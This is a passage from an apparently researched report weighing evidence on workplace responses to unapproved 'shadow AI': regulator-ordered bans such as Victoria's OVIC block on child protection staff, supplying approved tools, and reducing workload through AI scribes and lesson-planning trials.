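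The database also doesn't show whether the tool was approved. Courts usually don't record which tool a lawyer used. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found a named tool in only 117. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Even a named tool could be approved at one firm and forbidden at another.

Workload is also missing from the rulings, but the courts have better data on it than any hospital or school. American federal courts publish their dockets, which list the filings and deadlines in each case. A researcher could count each sanctioned lawyer's other deadlines in the week of the false filing and compare that week with the same lawyer's other weeks. If false citations came disproportionately from crowded weeks, this would be much stronger evidence about time pressure than lawyers' explanations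 to a judge after being caught.

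## Evidence on bans

Employers who ban AI tools rarely publish what happened afterwards. The best-documented workplace ban was ordered by OVIC, the privacy regulator in Victoria, for child protection workers after one of them used ChatGPT to draft a court report, but its results aren't public. Most of the other evidence comes from Italy, which lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and from surveys that ask people what they would do under a ban.

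### The argument for prohibition

OVIC accepted that generative AI can be useful in some kinds of work, but it argued for a ban because of the harm a single mistake can do. If a chatbot's error could help send a child back to a dangerous home, a rule that most staff follow most of the time isn't good enough. OVIC concluded that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The same reasoning applies to a wrong dose in a patient's record.

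In October 2023, about a month after the worker drafted the report, the department issued guidance telling staff not to enter client or case information into public AI tools and to avoid using them for child protection queries. OVIC thought the content was broadly adequate. However, the guidance also told staff to do their own risk assessment, which diluted the prohibitions, and the department hadn't trained anyone to do one. Two lunchtime talks on AI drew 550 and 500 people but dealt mostly with phishing and other outside attacks. The department also couldn't see what staff typed into chatbots, so it couldn't tell whether they followed the guidance.

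The weak point in OVIC's argument is that the worker used ChatGPT before the guidance came out. The case therefore shows what happened without specific rules on AI, not that the guidance failed. A supporter of the ban could reply that nobody could tell whether the guidance worked, and that an employer should have to show that it does before relying on it to protect children. This was roughly OVIC's position. It said the department could apply to have the technical blocks lifted if it produced evidence of better controls, and that the evidence would have to meet "the highest standards".

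### What the regulator ordered

OVIC's compliance notice of 3 September 2024 combined a written prohibition with a technical block.

| Action | What the department had to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for official duties | By 24 September 2024 |
| 2 | Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grammarly | 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
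| 3 | Scan regularly for similar new tools and block those too | 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| 4 | Prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot | 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| 5 | Notify OVIC on carrying out each of the first four actions | On completion |
| 6 | Report to OVIC on how well the first four actions were working | 3 March and 3 September in both 2025 and 2026 |

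The department would have committed a criminal offence if it had ignored the notice. The notice therefore put pressure on the employer, whereas the Rotorua memo threatened individual staff.

The fourth action shows that OVIC was worried about more than leaks. An enterprise contract for Microsoft 365 Copilot would have dealt with much of the disclosure risk, but not with errors in Copilot's drafts. Peta McCannon, the head of the department, agreed in her reply to OVIC that unchecked output from "secure and sanctioned" tools was a significant risk. She also called the court report an isolated incident.

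The order did not cover the AI features built into common search engines. Banning search engines would have been impractical, but a non-existent case apparently got into a British prosecutor's High Court argument through an AI answer in a search result.

None of the six actions gave the workers more time or a different tool. The worker in the original case said they had used ChatGPT partly to save time. Their former colleagues presumably had as many reports to write after the block as before.

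### The missing results

The deadlines for all four efficacy reports have passed, but people outside the government still can't tell whether the block worked. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), which covers the period in which the first report was due, describes the notice but not its effects. OVIC's *Question on notice*, a set of written answers to a parliamentary committee in 2026, lists lessons from the regulator's work on generative AI but gives no results from the block. OVIC's web page on the investigation, last updated in September 2024, has no efficacy reports either.

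Published records of visits to ChatGPT might not show whether a ban has stopped staff from using it. A working block brings recorded visits close to zero even if staff have switched to their phones.

A better test would be to repeat the department's review of case files. Before the block, reviewers found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of 796 cases, or about one in eight. They could now read a mix of older and newer files with the dates removed. If they suspected ChatGPT in one in eight of the older files and one in fifty of the newer ones, the block probably contributed to the drop. A small difference would mean little, since the reviewers often struggled to tell whether a passage came from ChatGPT. AI writing may also have become harder to recognise.

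The technical requirements lapsed on 5 November 2026, and neither OVIC nor the department seems to have announced a replacement. The department may have kept the block voluntarily. The written direction in the first action had no end date, so it may still apply.

OVIC's general guidance for the Victorian public sector still applies. The June 2026 version, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector*, tells public bodies to make sure staff don't enter personal information into public AI tools. Staff may enter only information that is already public or approved for release. OVIC also expects employers to assess security risks, train staff, make them check the output, and report any improper disclosure.

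OVIC's June revision clarified that staff should not use public tools to make decisions or assessments that may have consequences for people. This would rule out most of what the child protection worker did. In one of OVIC's invented examples, an employee writes a parole report with a chatbot, and a supervisor notices the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report. In the real child protection case, the team manager signed the report off.

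OVIC doesn't list blocking among its minimum expectations. Unless the department has kept its block, child protection workers are back under the kind of control that OVIC considered too weak in 2024. A better AI model doesn't make it safer to send a child's details to an outside company, although OVIC had said that better models might change the risks, and models have improved a lot since then.

OVIC will probably issue few similar orders. Commissioner Sean Morrison told the Victorian parliament's Integrity and Oversight Committee in February 2026 that his office now relies more on preliminary inquiries, according to the transcript of the hearing, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25*. A full investigation can take six months or a year, which is a long time for a small regulator. In a preliminary inquiry, an agency can admit a problem and fix it without a compliance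 notice. This probably gets results faster, but it may leave less on the public record.

### Italy's block

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service was unavailable in the country until late April. This let economists compare the output of Italian software developers with that of developers in nearby countries that still had access. If output changed only in Italy, the block was the likely cause.

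The best-known result, now out of date, comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. They measured output by releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish. On an average day only 2.4% of the developers published a release, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Total activity didn't change significantly, and developers who listed no employer or other organisation were unaffected.

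A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, apart from small falls on routine tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two business days of the block, and the effect then shrank. ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing them down before the block. That was a reasonable worry with early 2023 models, but it probably tells us little about developers using today's much better ones.

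The evidence that people got round the block also weakened. The 2023 paper reported a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, and suggested that developers had lost two days to setting them up. The later paper calls the evidence for this "tentative". The measures covered internet users in general, so they don't show how many people reached ChatGPT this way, or whether any of them were at work.

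Unlike employees under an employer's ban, Italian developers did not risk a disciplinary hearing during Italy's block. They could also switch to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that remained available, without circumventing the block. If many did, that would help explain why output barely changed. The later study also covers only the first four working days of the block, because Easter followed, so it can't show what people do in the second year of a ban.

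### Who says they would stop

Some people are more willing than others to obey a ban. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed students at the Norwegian School of Economics about their use of ChatGPT and how they would respond if the university allowed or banned it. Women already used it less than men, and a ban substantially widened the gap in intended use. Similarly, male GPs in Britain were nearly twice as likely as female GPs to use AI tools they had found themselves.

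Counting users can exaggerate what a ban achieves if the people who obey it were already careful, which is plausible but untested. In an invented example, 100 people use an unapproved chatbot. Sixty are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a year. The other forty are careless, and each has a 10% chance. Their employer can expect 4.6 leaks a year. If a ban stops fifty of the careful users and ten of the careless ones, use falls by 60%, but expected leaks fall by only about a third, to 3.1.

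In a 2024 survey by the software company Software AG, nearly half of workers said they would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. Answers like this are weak evidence because it is easy to sound defiant in an anonymous survey, and some of these people would surely stop after a colleague received a formal warning. Others who promise to comply might find it harder at the end of a long shift with six notes left to write. The Norwegian students were also describing what they intended to do, and a student with an essay due is in a different position from a nurse.

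Reports of past behaviour are somewhat better evidence. In PagerDuty's survey, two-thirds of the office workers who used AI had used a tool they believed their employer forbade. This shows that many people break bans at least once, but not how many gave up the tools because of a ban. To find that out, an employer would have to ask the same staff before and after introducing one. It is also unclear whether harsher penalties work. Judges have imposed larger fines for invented citations, but it isn't obvious that the fines, rather than better AI tools, have reduced the number of new cases.

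### New York City's reversal

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023. The education department cited concerns about harm to students' learning and about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Schools could still ask for access in order to teach about AI.

The schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy in May. He wrote that the initial caution had overlooked how AI could help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. The city would offer schools resources and examples instead.

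The reversal is poor evidence that bans fail, because Banks's stated reasons had little to do with whether people had obeyed the ban. The block could have little effect on homework anyway, since students could use ChatGPT at home.

Samsung's ban in the same year had a better chance of working. The company wanted to keep its source code out of outside chatbots, and the code was on its own computers. Few engineers would retype thousands of lines into a phone, but a doctor can type a question about a rare disease on any device in thirty seconds. A block should therefore prevent more disclosure when the confidential material is long and hard to move than when it fits in a sentence or two.

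### Phones and agents

A website block works only on devices and networks the employer controls, so it doesn't cover a worker's own phone on a mobile connection. In April 2024 the Victorian government told OVIC that public bodies were generally aware of official AI projects but knew much less about individual staff use. In OVIC's 2024 survey, 48% of public organisations said they weren't using generative AI. Some of them were probably mistaken, since almost 13% of staff in the child protection worker's department had opened ChatGPT's website on work devices in six months.

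Website blocks also work poorly against AI agents that run on a work computer. Canale and Soulis explain that employers could detect chatbots in web traffic because staff used them in a browser. An agent's traffic, however, can look like that of ordinary software, and a small homemade agent may not appear on any list of installed programs.

Canale and Soulis tested their detector on 12 simulated agents and on harmless programs that behaved similarly. Two simple rules based only on a program's behavior flagged all of the harmless programs. Their detector, which also considered which outside service a program was contacting, flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the test runs. This is encouraging, but they ran the tests on a single computer.

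Because the simpler rules raise false alarms, an employer that used them to discipline staff would accuse developers who had done nothing wrong. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to show users a notice to acknowledge, without blocking anything. An employer could use such notices to learn which agents staff want before deciding whether to ban them.

### Use, disclosure and concealment

Blocking AI tools almost certainly reduces their use on work devices. It probably reduces total use as well, because switching to a phone takes effort and some people would rather follow the rule, but the size of that reduction is unknown. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves the remaining risk close to what it was before. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody measured the effect in a real workplace.

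The effect of bans on data leaks is harder to judge. Canale and Soulis also cite an IBM study of breached organisations, one in five of which reported a breach involving shadow AI. Those with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. These figures suggest that leaks through unapproved tools are expensive, but they don't show that bans prevent them. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may have had weak security in other ways.

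A ban can also make a leak harder to investigate. The Victorian department could identify the people who had visited ChatGPT because they had used its devices. If the next worker uses a personal phone, the department will have no such log and may again have to rely on a lawyer noticing strange language.

People hide their AI use even without a ban. In the Melbourne study, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI, although only 6% of workers said their organisation banned generative AI. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Embarrassment, or fear of looking replaceable, could explain much of this. Before OVIC ordered the block, almost nobody answered the Victorian department's email about ChatGPT either.

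A ban gives people who keep using AI tools another reason to hide it, but it may also reduce the number who use them. None of these studies compared concealment before and after a ban, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. Concealment makes errors harder to catch. A manager who knows that a chatbot drafted a report can check it for invented details, but a worker who might lose their job for using one is unlikely to tell the manager.

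## Evidence on approved tools

An approved tool gives staff another way to get their work done, one they don't need to hide. The best figures on whether staff switch come from a company that monitors its customers' network traffic. As employers set up official accounts, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell by about two-fifths in a year. But the number of AI users tripled, so more people may have been using personal accounts at the end of the year than at the start.

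### Missing, slow and poor tools

Many people started using AI at work before their employers offered any. In April 2025 the market research firm IDC (2025) found that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work, and 17% used tools they paid for themselves. Only 23% used tools from their organisation. According to Fortune, MIT's Project NANDA found that staff used personal AI tools at more than 90% of companies, but only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. So at least half of the companies had staff using their own tools but no official subscription.

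Official projects can also take too long. Project NANDA found that many were stuck in pilots while staff used ChatGPT several times a day, and TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* attributes much of the unapproved use in American hospitals to slow roll-outs. Swedish physicians described a similar gap.

An employer may also supply a tool that covers only one task. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed doctors, medical students and other clinicians at a university medical centre in Tucson, Arizona, in May and June 2026. The only official AI tool there drafted clinical notes, so it couldn't replace a chatbot that people used for email. In the previous six months, 43 of the 44 respondents had used other AI tools for work tasks besides note-taking. More than 60% had used AI to write emails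 or draft letters, and 59% to search or summarise research.

The 43 out of 44 figure is much less impressive than it looks. About 2,000 people could have answered, and those who like AI were probably keener to do so. The survey also counted tools that many people would not think of as unapproved, such as the AI answers in Google's search results and writing aids like Grammarly.

Other surveys asked whether the approved tools were good enough. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American employees in which 52% had access to approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. In IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, nearly 40% of workers preferred outside tools for their features. In the hospital survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), about a quarter of the care providers who had used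 unauthorised tools did so mainly for the same reason.

BlackFog's *Shadow AI Statistics Every Security Leader Should Know In 2026* reports that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their company provided no approved option. That doesn't mean they would stop using unapproved tools if the company did provide an approved one.

### People who use both

Most people with an official AI tool apparently also use others. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of those with access to their employer's AI, 88% also used personal AI tools for business tasks, "often to save time". People who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving a significant amount of time as people who used only the employer's tools. Gartner advises employers to make the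 official tools better to use.

The time savings may be due more to the people than the tools, because someone who uses AI all day is more likely both to have several accounts and to save a lot of time. Some employers allow personal tools for harmless tasks, and Gartner doesn't report how many of the 88% were breaking a rule.

Better support may not be enough to prevent unapproved AI use. Gartner also found that managers and executives made up 73% of the highly productive AI users, while ordinary staff often got too little support and guidance. If poor support were the main cause of unapproved use, managers should do less of it than ordinary staff, but senior decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey did about twice as much.

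Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why good approved tools aren't enough to prevent unapproved use. Among the 340 employees they studied, those with inadequate company AI were more frustrated with it but less afraid of missing out, that is, of falling behind others in using AI.

Frustration presumably pushes people towards outside tools. A worker whose company chatbot can't read a spreadsheet will be tempted to paste the figures into one that can. Fear of missing out probably pushes them that way too, but a poor company tool reduces that fear, because there is less to catch up with if nobody in the office is doing anything impressive with AI. A better company tool could therefore make people less frustrated but more anxious to keep up, so unapproved use could rise or fall.

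Liu and colleagues also found that the drop in fear was larger among employees who saw AI as sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree with its users. Perhaps these employees doubt that their colleagues are getting far ahead with a chatbot that mostly tells them what they want to hear. All of this comes from a survey, so the causation could also run the other way. For example, someone who already uses an excellent chatbot at home may find the company's version inadequate.

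### Personal accounts before and after

Traffic records avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on what people admit. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling network traffic, published figures on its customers in its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report. The data run from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. Over that year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share with organisation-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%.

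The number of AI users at the average organisation tripled over the same period. The table applies Netskope's percentages to an imaginary company that started the year with 100 AI users.

| Accounts used | Share before | Share after | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 74 | 114 |
| Organisation's only | 21% | 53% | 21 | 159 |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 4 | 27 |

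The number of people using a personal account rises from 78 to 141, although their share falls. If the share had stayed at 78%, there would be 234 of them, so official accounts might have kept as many as 93 people off personal ones. The real number could be much smaller, since some of the new users may have tried AI only because their employer gave them an account. The calculation is also rough, because the growth figure describes an average organisation and the shares may not.

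The overlap between personal and official account use grew mainly because many more people had official accounts. About 16% of people with an official account also used a personal one at the start of the year, and about 15% did at the end. Netskope, however, takes the growing overlap as a sign that official tools lack features or convenience that people want.

That 15% is far below Gartner's 88%. Part of the gap must come from what each company could measure. Netskope records only traffic that passes through its software, which excludes a nurse's own phone on a mobile connection. Gartner surveyed people, who could count any use on any device, even a single use. It also included people who had access to the official tool but rarely used it. If both figures are roughly right, most personal use by people with official accounts happens where their employers can't see it, and Netskope's data overstate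 how much personal use official accounts replaced.

Organisations were blocking AI tools as well as supplying approved ones. Netskope found that 90% of organisations blocked at least some AI applications, and the average organisation blocked ten. Some people may have moved to official accounts because their old tool stopped working on the office network.

One small case suggests that blocking can matter a good deal. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an unnamed customer whose staff used at least seven other AI platforms even though it had Microsoft Copilot as its approved tool. After the organisation blocked unwanted platforms and added warnings and checks before people submitted a prompt, prompts sent outside Copilot fell from 446 to 32 in 30 days.

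Aona sells the software that did the blocking and the counting. The software runs as a browser extension, so it would have missed anyone who moved to a phone. Its inspection also recorded 8,904 visits to unapproved AI sites, about 20 for each of the 446 prompts in the baseline, so it may have missed many prompts or counted them over a shorter period. Still, those prompts came from people who had Copilot, so supplying it had clearly not been enough to stop them using unapproved tools.

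*Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a Black Book Market Research survey in which front-line staff at organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use unapproved AI every week. Only 136 front-line staff took part, and mature governance can include training, monitoring and bans as well as approved tools. Hospitals that manage AI well may also be better run in general, which could explain some of the difference.

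#### The 89% claim

Advocates of supplying tools often cite a much larger effect, an 89% fall in unauthorised use. An opinion article in TechRadar attributes it to one healthcare system that replaced a ban with approved tools, but doesn't name the system or give a source. *Shadow AI explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, also first attributes the figure to a single unnamed healthcare system. Further down, the page presents it as a general rule about what happens "when approved tools are provided", credited to the trade publication Healthcare Brew, and later as a result that "healthcare organizations" in general achieved.

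Nobody in this chain says how many people worked at the hospital, how long it waited, or how it measured use that staff had a reason to hide. The hospital and its result may be real, but the result is no basis for deciding what to buy until somebody identifies the hospital.

An employer could get a better estimate quite cheaply. Licences often reach departments in stages, so it could compare visits to ChatGPT in departments that have the official tool with visits in those still waiting for it. It would also need an anonymous survey to measure use on personal phones.

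### What a contract changes

Moving the same work to an approved account can reduce disclosure risk even if the AI model is identical. Okta's *What is shadow AI?* explains that the provider's policy and the type of account determine whether the provider retains what people type, logs it, or may use it for training. A business contract can settle these terms for everyone, so confidentiality no longer depends on each nurse finding the right setting.

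In American healthcare, whether sharing the data is lawful also depends on the contract. Before an outside company can process patient information, the hospital needs a business associate agreement that sets out how the company must handle, store and protect it. Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals, points out that unapproved tools usually lack one. A doctor could therefore break privacy law by pasting a discharge summary into the same chatbot that another doctor uses lawfully under such an agreement.

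Under European law, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The TechRadar article points out that an employer can't answer fully if some of that data is in accounts it doesn't know about. The employer can't delete that data either, and the worker may take the account with them when they leave.

The other main benefit of approved tools is audit logs. In the Victorian child protection case, the regulator could only infer whether the worker had entered the family's details, but a business account that recorded prompts would have shown it.

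Logs may also put people off approved tools. In TrustedTech's survey, some senior users of shadow AI feared their careers would suffer if their organisation saw how often they used AI. A manager who doesn't want her boss to know she needs help writing a performance review has a reason to keep using her personal account, however good the official tool is. Employers could reduce this problem by saying who can read the logs and for what purposes.

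All these protections depend on people using the right account. Paterson (2026) argues in *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* that workers don't distinguish between the AI tools their company pays for and free ones. He runs Harmonic Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

Approved tools also carry disclosure risk. Censinet attributes 20% of data breaches to shadow AI, seven percentage points more than to approved AI tools, which implies about 13% for approved tools. These figures don't account for how many people used each kind of tool, so they don't show which is safer per user. In Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, the Netskope researcher Gianpietro Cutolo says organisations in Europe are moving from personal to managed tools, but regulated data such as health records still dominates breaches of their data rules.

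### What it leaves alone

A contract doesn't make a chatbot's answers correct. The law firm whose approved platform generated eight fake cases had presumably handled confidentiality well.

*Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* describes a more careful start, in which hospital clinicians spent two months using a business chatbot that met American health privacy rules. They kept using it and said it made them more efficient. Over time they reported using it less for clinical reasoning and more for documentation, summaries and communication. The researchers think clinicians tried many things at first and then settled on tasks where the tool was fast, helpful and less risky. That would be a good sign, though the evidence comes from the clinicians' own accounts. Concerns about invented content, unclear sources and privacy remained.

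Nobody knows whether staff check an approved tool's output less than they would check their own chatbot's. They might check it more, because they can ask a colleague for help without admitting to using an unapproved tool. Either way, checking takes the same time. Pungitore and Mosier advise clinicians to review emails for errors but to validate independently anything even loosely connected with patient care. A nurse who didn't have ten minutes to do that with ChatGPT still won't have them after the hospital buys a licence.

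An approved tool does let the employer check for errors. It can compare a sample of AI drafts with the final records to see how often staff corrected or missed mistakes. A hospital with logs would know which notes to read, whereas the Victorian reviewers had to guess from the writing style.

### Speed and trust

Even good tools can fail if they are introduced badly. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary on the Swedish study, Rader and Brownstein (2026) of Boston Children's Hospital treat unapproved AI as part of an old pattern. Before hospitals had secure ways to share pictures, clinicians photographed wounds on their own phones and sent the photos over messaging apps. Rader and Brownstein had previously argued that hospitals should follow clinicians' lead and bring the tools they use into a safe environment. They still think so, but now argue that moving quickly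 is not enough. Their grid classifies institutional responses by speed and by investment in trust.

| | Low investment in trust | High investment in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Doctors quietly use unauthorised tools, and nobody monitors the risk | Rules are open and well meant but too slow to meet clinical need, so workarounds continue |
| Fast response | Tools arrive without regulatory legitimacy or clear communication, and risk a backlash | Staff move to trusted, approved tools that meet their needs |

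Rader and Brownstein classify shadow AI today as slow and low-trust, and warn that speed alone will not close the gap. Their example is the Federated Data Platform, for which NHS England gave the American company Palantir a multiyear contract. NHS England credits the platform with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres and a 36% fall in the average delay for long-stay patients. Yet over about four months in mid-2026, roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records through the national opt-out, which a health minister linked to press coverage of Palantir's role. In July, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government prepare to drop the platform in February 2027, when the contract allows it.

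This is good evidence that useful technology can lose public support, but it has little bearing on nurses' use of ChatGPT, because the platform is not a chatbot and the people who opted out were patients, not staff. In the grid, unapproved use continues in both slow cells, however much trust the hospital has built. In the fast, low-trust cell, the predicted problem is backlash rather than workarounds. Speed therefore seems to matter more for getting staff to switch, and trust for keeping the approved tool available. If a scandal forced a hospital to withdraw its AI scribe, clinicians who had got used to it might well go back to their personal accounts.

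Staff also need reasons to trust the tool. Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools, advises hospitals to involve clinicians in choosing them, because clinicians may otherwise go back to the tools they prefer. This is sensible advice, since the people who write the notes know best whether an AI scribe works well on a noisy ward.

### Sandboxes and medical device law

A sandbox is a controlled setting for trying a new tool before general release. Healthcare Innovation's *How Should Health System IT Leaders Respond to ‘Shadow AI’?*, an interview with the technology chief of Wolters Kluwer's health division, recommends that hospitals set up sandboxes and carry out regular audits. A hospital might let doctors test several chatbots on invented patients, with no connection to live records. This should suit clinicians who use unauthorised tools out of curiosity, but it does very little for a clinician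 who has six notes to finish tonight and needs a tool that works with real patients.

Regulators run another kind of sandbox. By August 2027, EU member states must operate national AI regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test high-risk systems under official supervision. Rader and Brownstein see these as a way to combine speed with legitimacy. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement, and state programmes are only beginning to appear.

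Buying a licence doesn't exempt a hospital from medical device law. In the EU, diagnostic software must pass a conformity assessment even if the hospital has a contract that protects patient data. In the United States, a company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to market an AI tool for diagnosis or treatment. It can get this through 510(k) clearance, by showing that the tool is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market; through the De Novo route, for new kinds of lower-risk device; or through premarket approval, the most demanding route. Hospitals can choose among products that have passed these reviews, but they can't make a manufacturer complete them faster.

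The law therefore makes some unapproved uses much easier to replace than others. A hospital can offer an approved tool for letters and emails fairly soon, but many clinicians also want help with diagnosis. In the Tucson survey, 28 of the 44 respondents had used AI tools for diagnosis or clinical decisions. If the hospital supplies only a good writing assistant, the remaining unapproved use will be concentrated in diagnosis, where a missed error can do the most harm.

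## Evidence on reducing the workload

Bans and approved tools both leave people with as much work as before. If overload drives them to use unapproved AI, reducing the workload is the only one of the three responses that removes the motive. It should also leave them time to check the AI's output.

Employers can reduce workload by hiring people, cutting caseloads or dropping paperwork, or by giving staff AI tools that do part of the job faster. AI is usually cheaper than hiring, and researchers have run several trials of it with teachers and doctors. In most of these trials AI shortened the task, but it is much less clear that it shortened the working day.

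### Teachers' hours after adopting AI

The 2026 YouGov survey of British teachers asked AI users about workload and hours separately. Kenney's article *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* reports that 51% said their workload had eased, 40% said it was the same and 9% said it had grown. Bett's *The state of AI in education 2026* (2026) reports that 35% were working fewer hours. According to Kenney, 55% worked as many hours as before and 4% worked more.

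At least 16% of the AI users must therefore have felt some relief without working less. Duncan Verry, a director at Bett, described teachers' experience to Government Technology: "The time comes back and something else fills it." Among teachers under 35, 41% worked fewer hours, compared with 26% of those over 55.

Among people who used AI daily or weekly, the most common savings were one hour a week (20%) and two hours a week (19%). Only 7% saved more than five hours. American teachers who used AI regularly gave much higher estimates to Gallup in 2025, averaging 5.9 hours a week, or about 12% of a 50-hour week. Both sets of figures rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, which is difficult to judge. Trials with a comparison group avoid some of that guesswork.

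### Two trials of lesson planning

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research in schools. The researchers recruited 259 science teachers at 68 schools and randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT and a short guide for planning. Teachers at the other schools avoided generative AI. All the teachers kept a weekly diary for ten weeks in the summer term of 2024.

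In a trial run by the research organisation NFER, teachers asked to use ChatGPT spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others, a saving of 31%. A panel of science teachers who didn't know the purpose of the study found no difference in the quality of the materials, though the teachers in the trial had chosen which ones to send in. They used the free ChatGPT 3.5, which is very weak by today's standards, so the size of the saving is mostly of historical interest.

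In the autumn of 2025, the charity's second trial tested Aila, a free lesson planner that follows England's national curriculum, with 464 primary teachers, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers assigned to Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, while the comparison group, who could use any other AI tool, spent three hours and 19 minutes. Independent assessors found the Aila group's materials no worse than the comparison group's.

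The 49-minute saving is surprisingly large because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, as the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* explains. If planning time were spread evenly across lessons, eliminating it for 7% of them would save only 14 minutes. Teachers probably used Aila for the lessons that take longest to plan, such as those on unfamiliar topics. But they filled in their own diaries and knew which group they were in, so some may have recorded the saving they expected. The saving in the ChatGPT trial is also surprisingly large, at 31%, given that teachers used the tool for about a third of lessons.

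Use fell during both trials. Many teachers preferred other AI tools to Aila, even though it was free, suitable and saved time. The comparison group in the Aila trial already had access to AI, which makes the extra time saved more impressive but also means the trial didn't measure how much time AI saves in total.

Teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time in both trials. Poet and Aston point out in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that checking the output may be a bigger task for these teachers. For example, a non-specialist teaching electricity for the first time can get a usable worksheet in two minutes, but she is less likely than a specialist to notice a wrong answer in it.

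Poet and Aston also advise against using public chatbots for pupil reports, because teachers shouldn't enter personal details. In the 2026 survey, 39% of AI users had used AI for reports and 13% for contributions to special needs documents. Faster lesson planning could reduce the risk of disclosing personal details only indirectly, by leaving teachers enough time in the evening to write the reports themselves.

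### Trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the largest randomised trial of AI scribes so far. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual method of writing notes. The two-month trial began in November 2024. The main measure was the time physicians spent writing notes, and the researchers measured strain with questionnaires. The table gives the difference between each scribe and the usual method, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

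| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so averages across all visits understate a scribe's effect when physicians use it. If all of Nabla's time savings came from the visits where physicians used it, it would have cut their writing time in those visits by about a third. But physicians used DAX slightly more often and saved almost no time, so heavier use might not help with every product.

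The scribe that saved no measurable time did at least as well on strain. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even if it takes as long. Physicians who were pleased to get a new tool may also have given more positive answers, since everyone knew which group they were in. The researchers say the results on strain need to be confirmed in larger trials.

A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin supports the same conclusion. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the software company provided no funding, whereas many figures in this field come from vendors. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all participants eventually get the tool but in random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The 66 practitioners' score for exhaustion and disengagement fell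 by 0.44 points with the scribe (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a review of such studies. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the scribe saved 0.36 hours of documentation time a day, or about 22 minutes.

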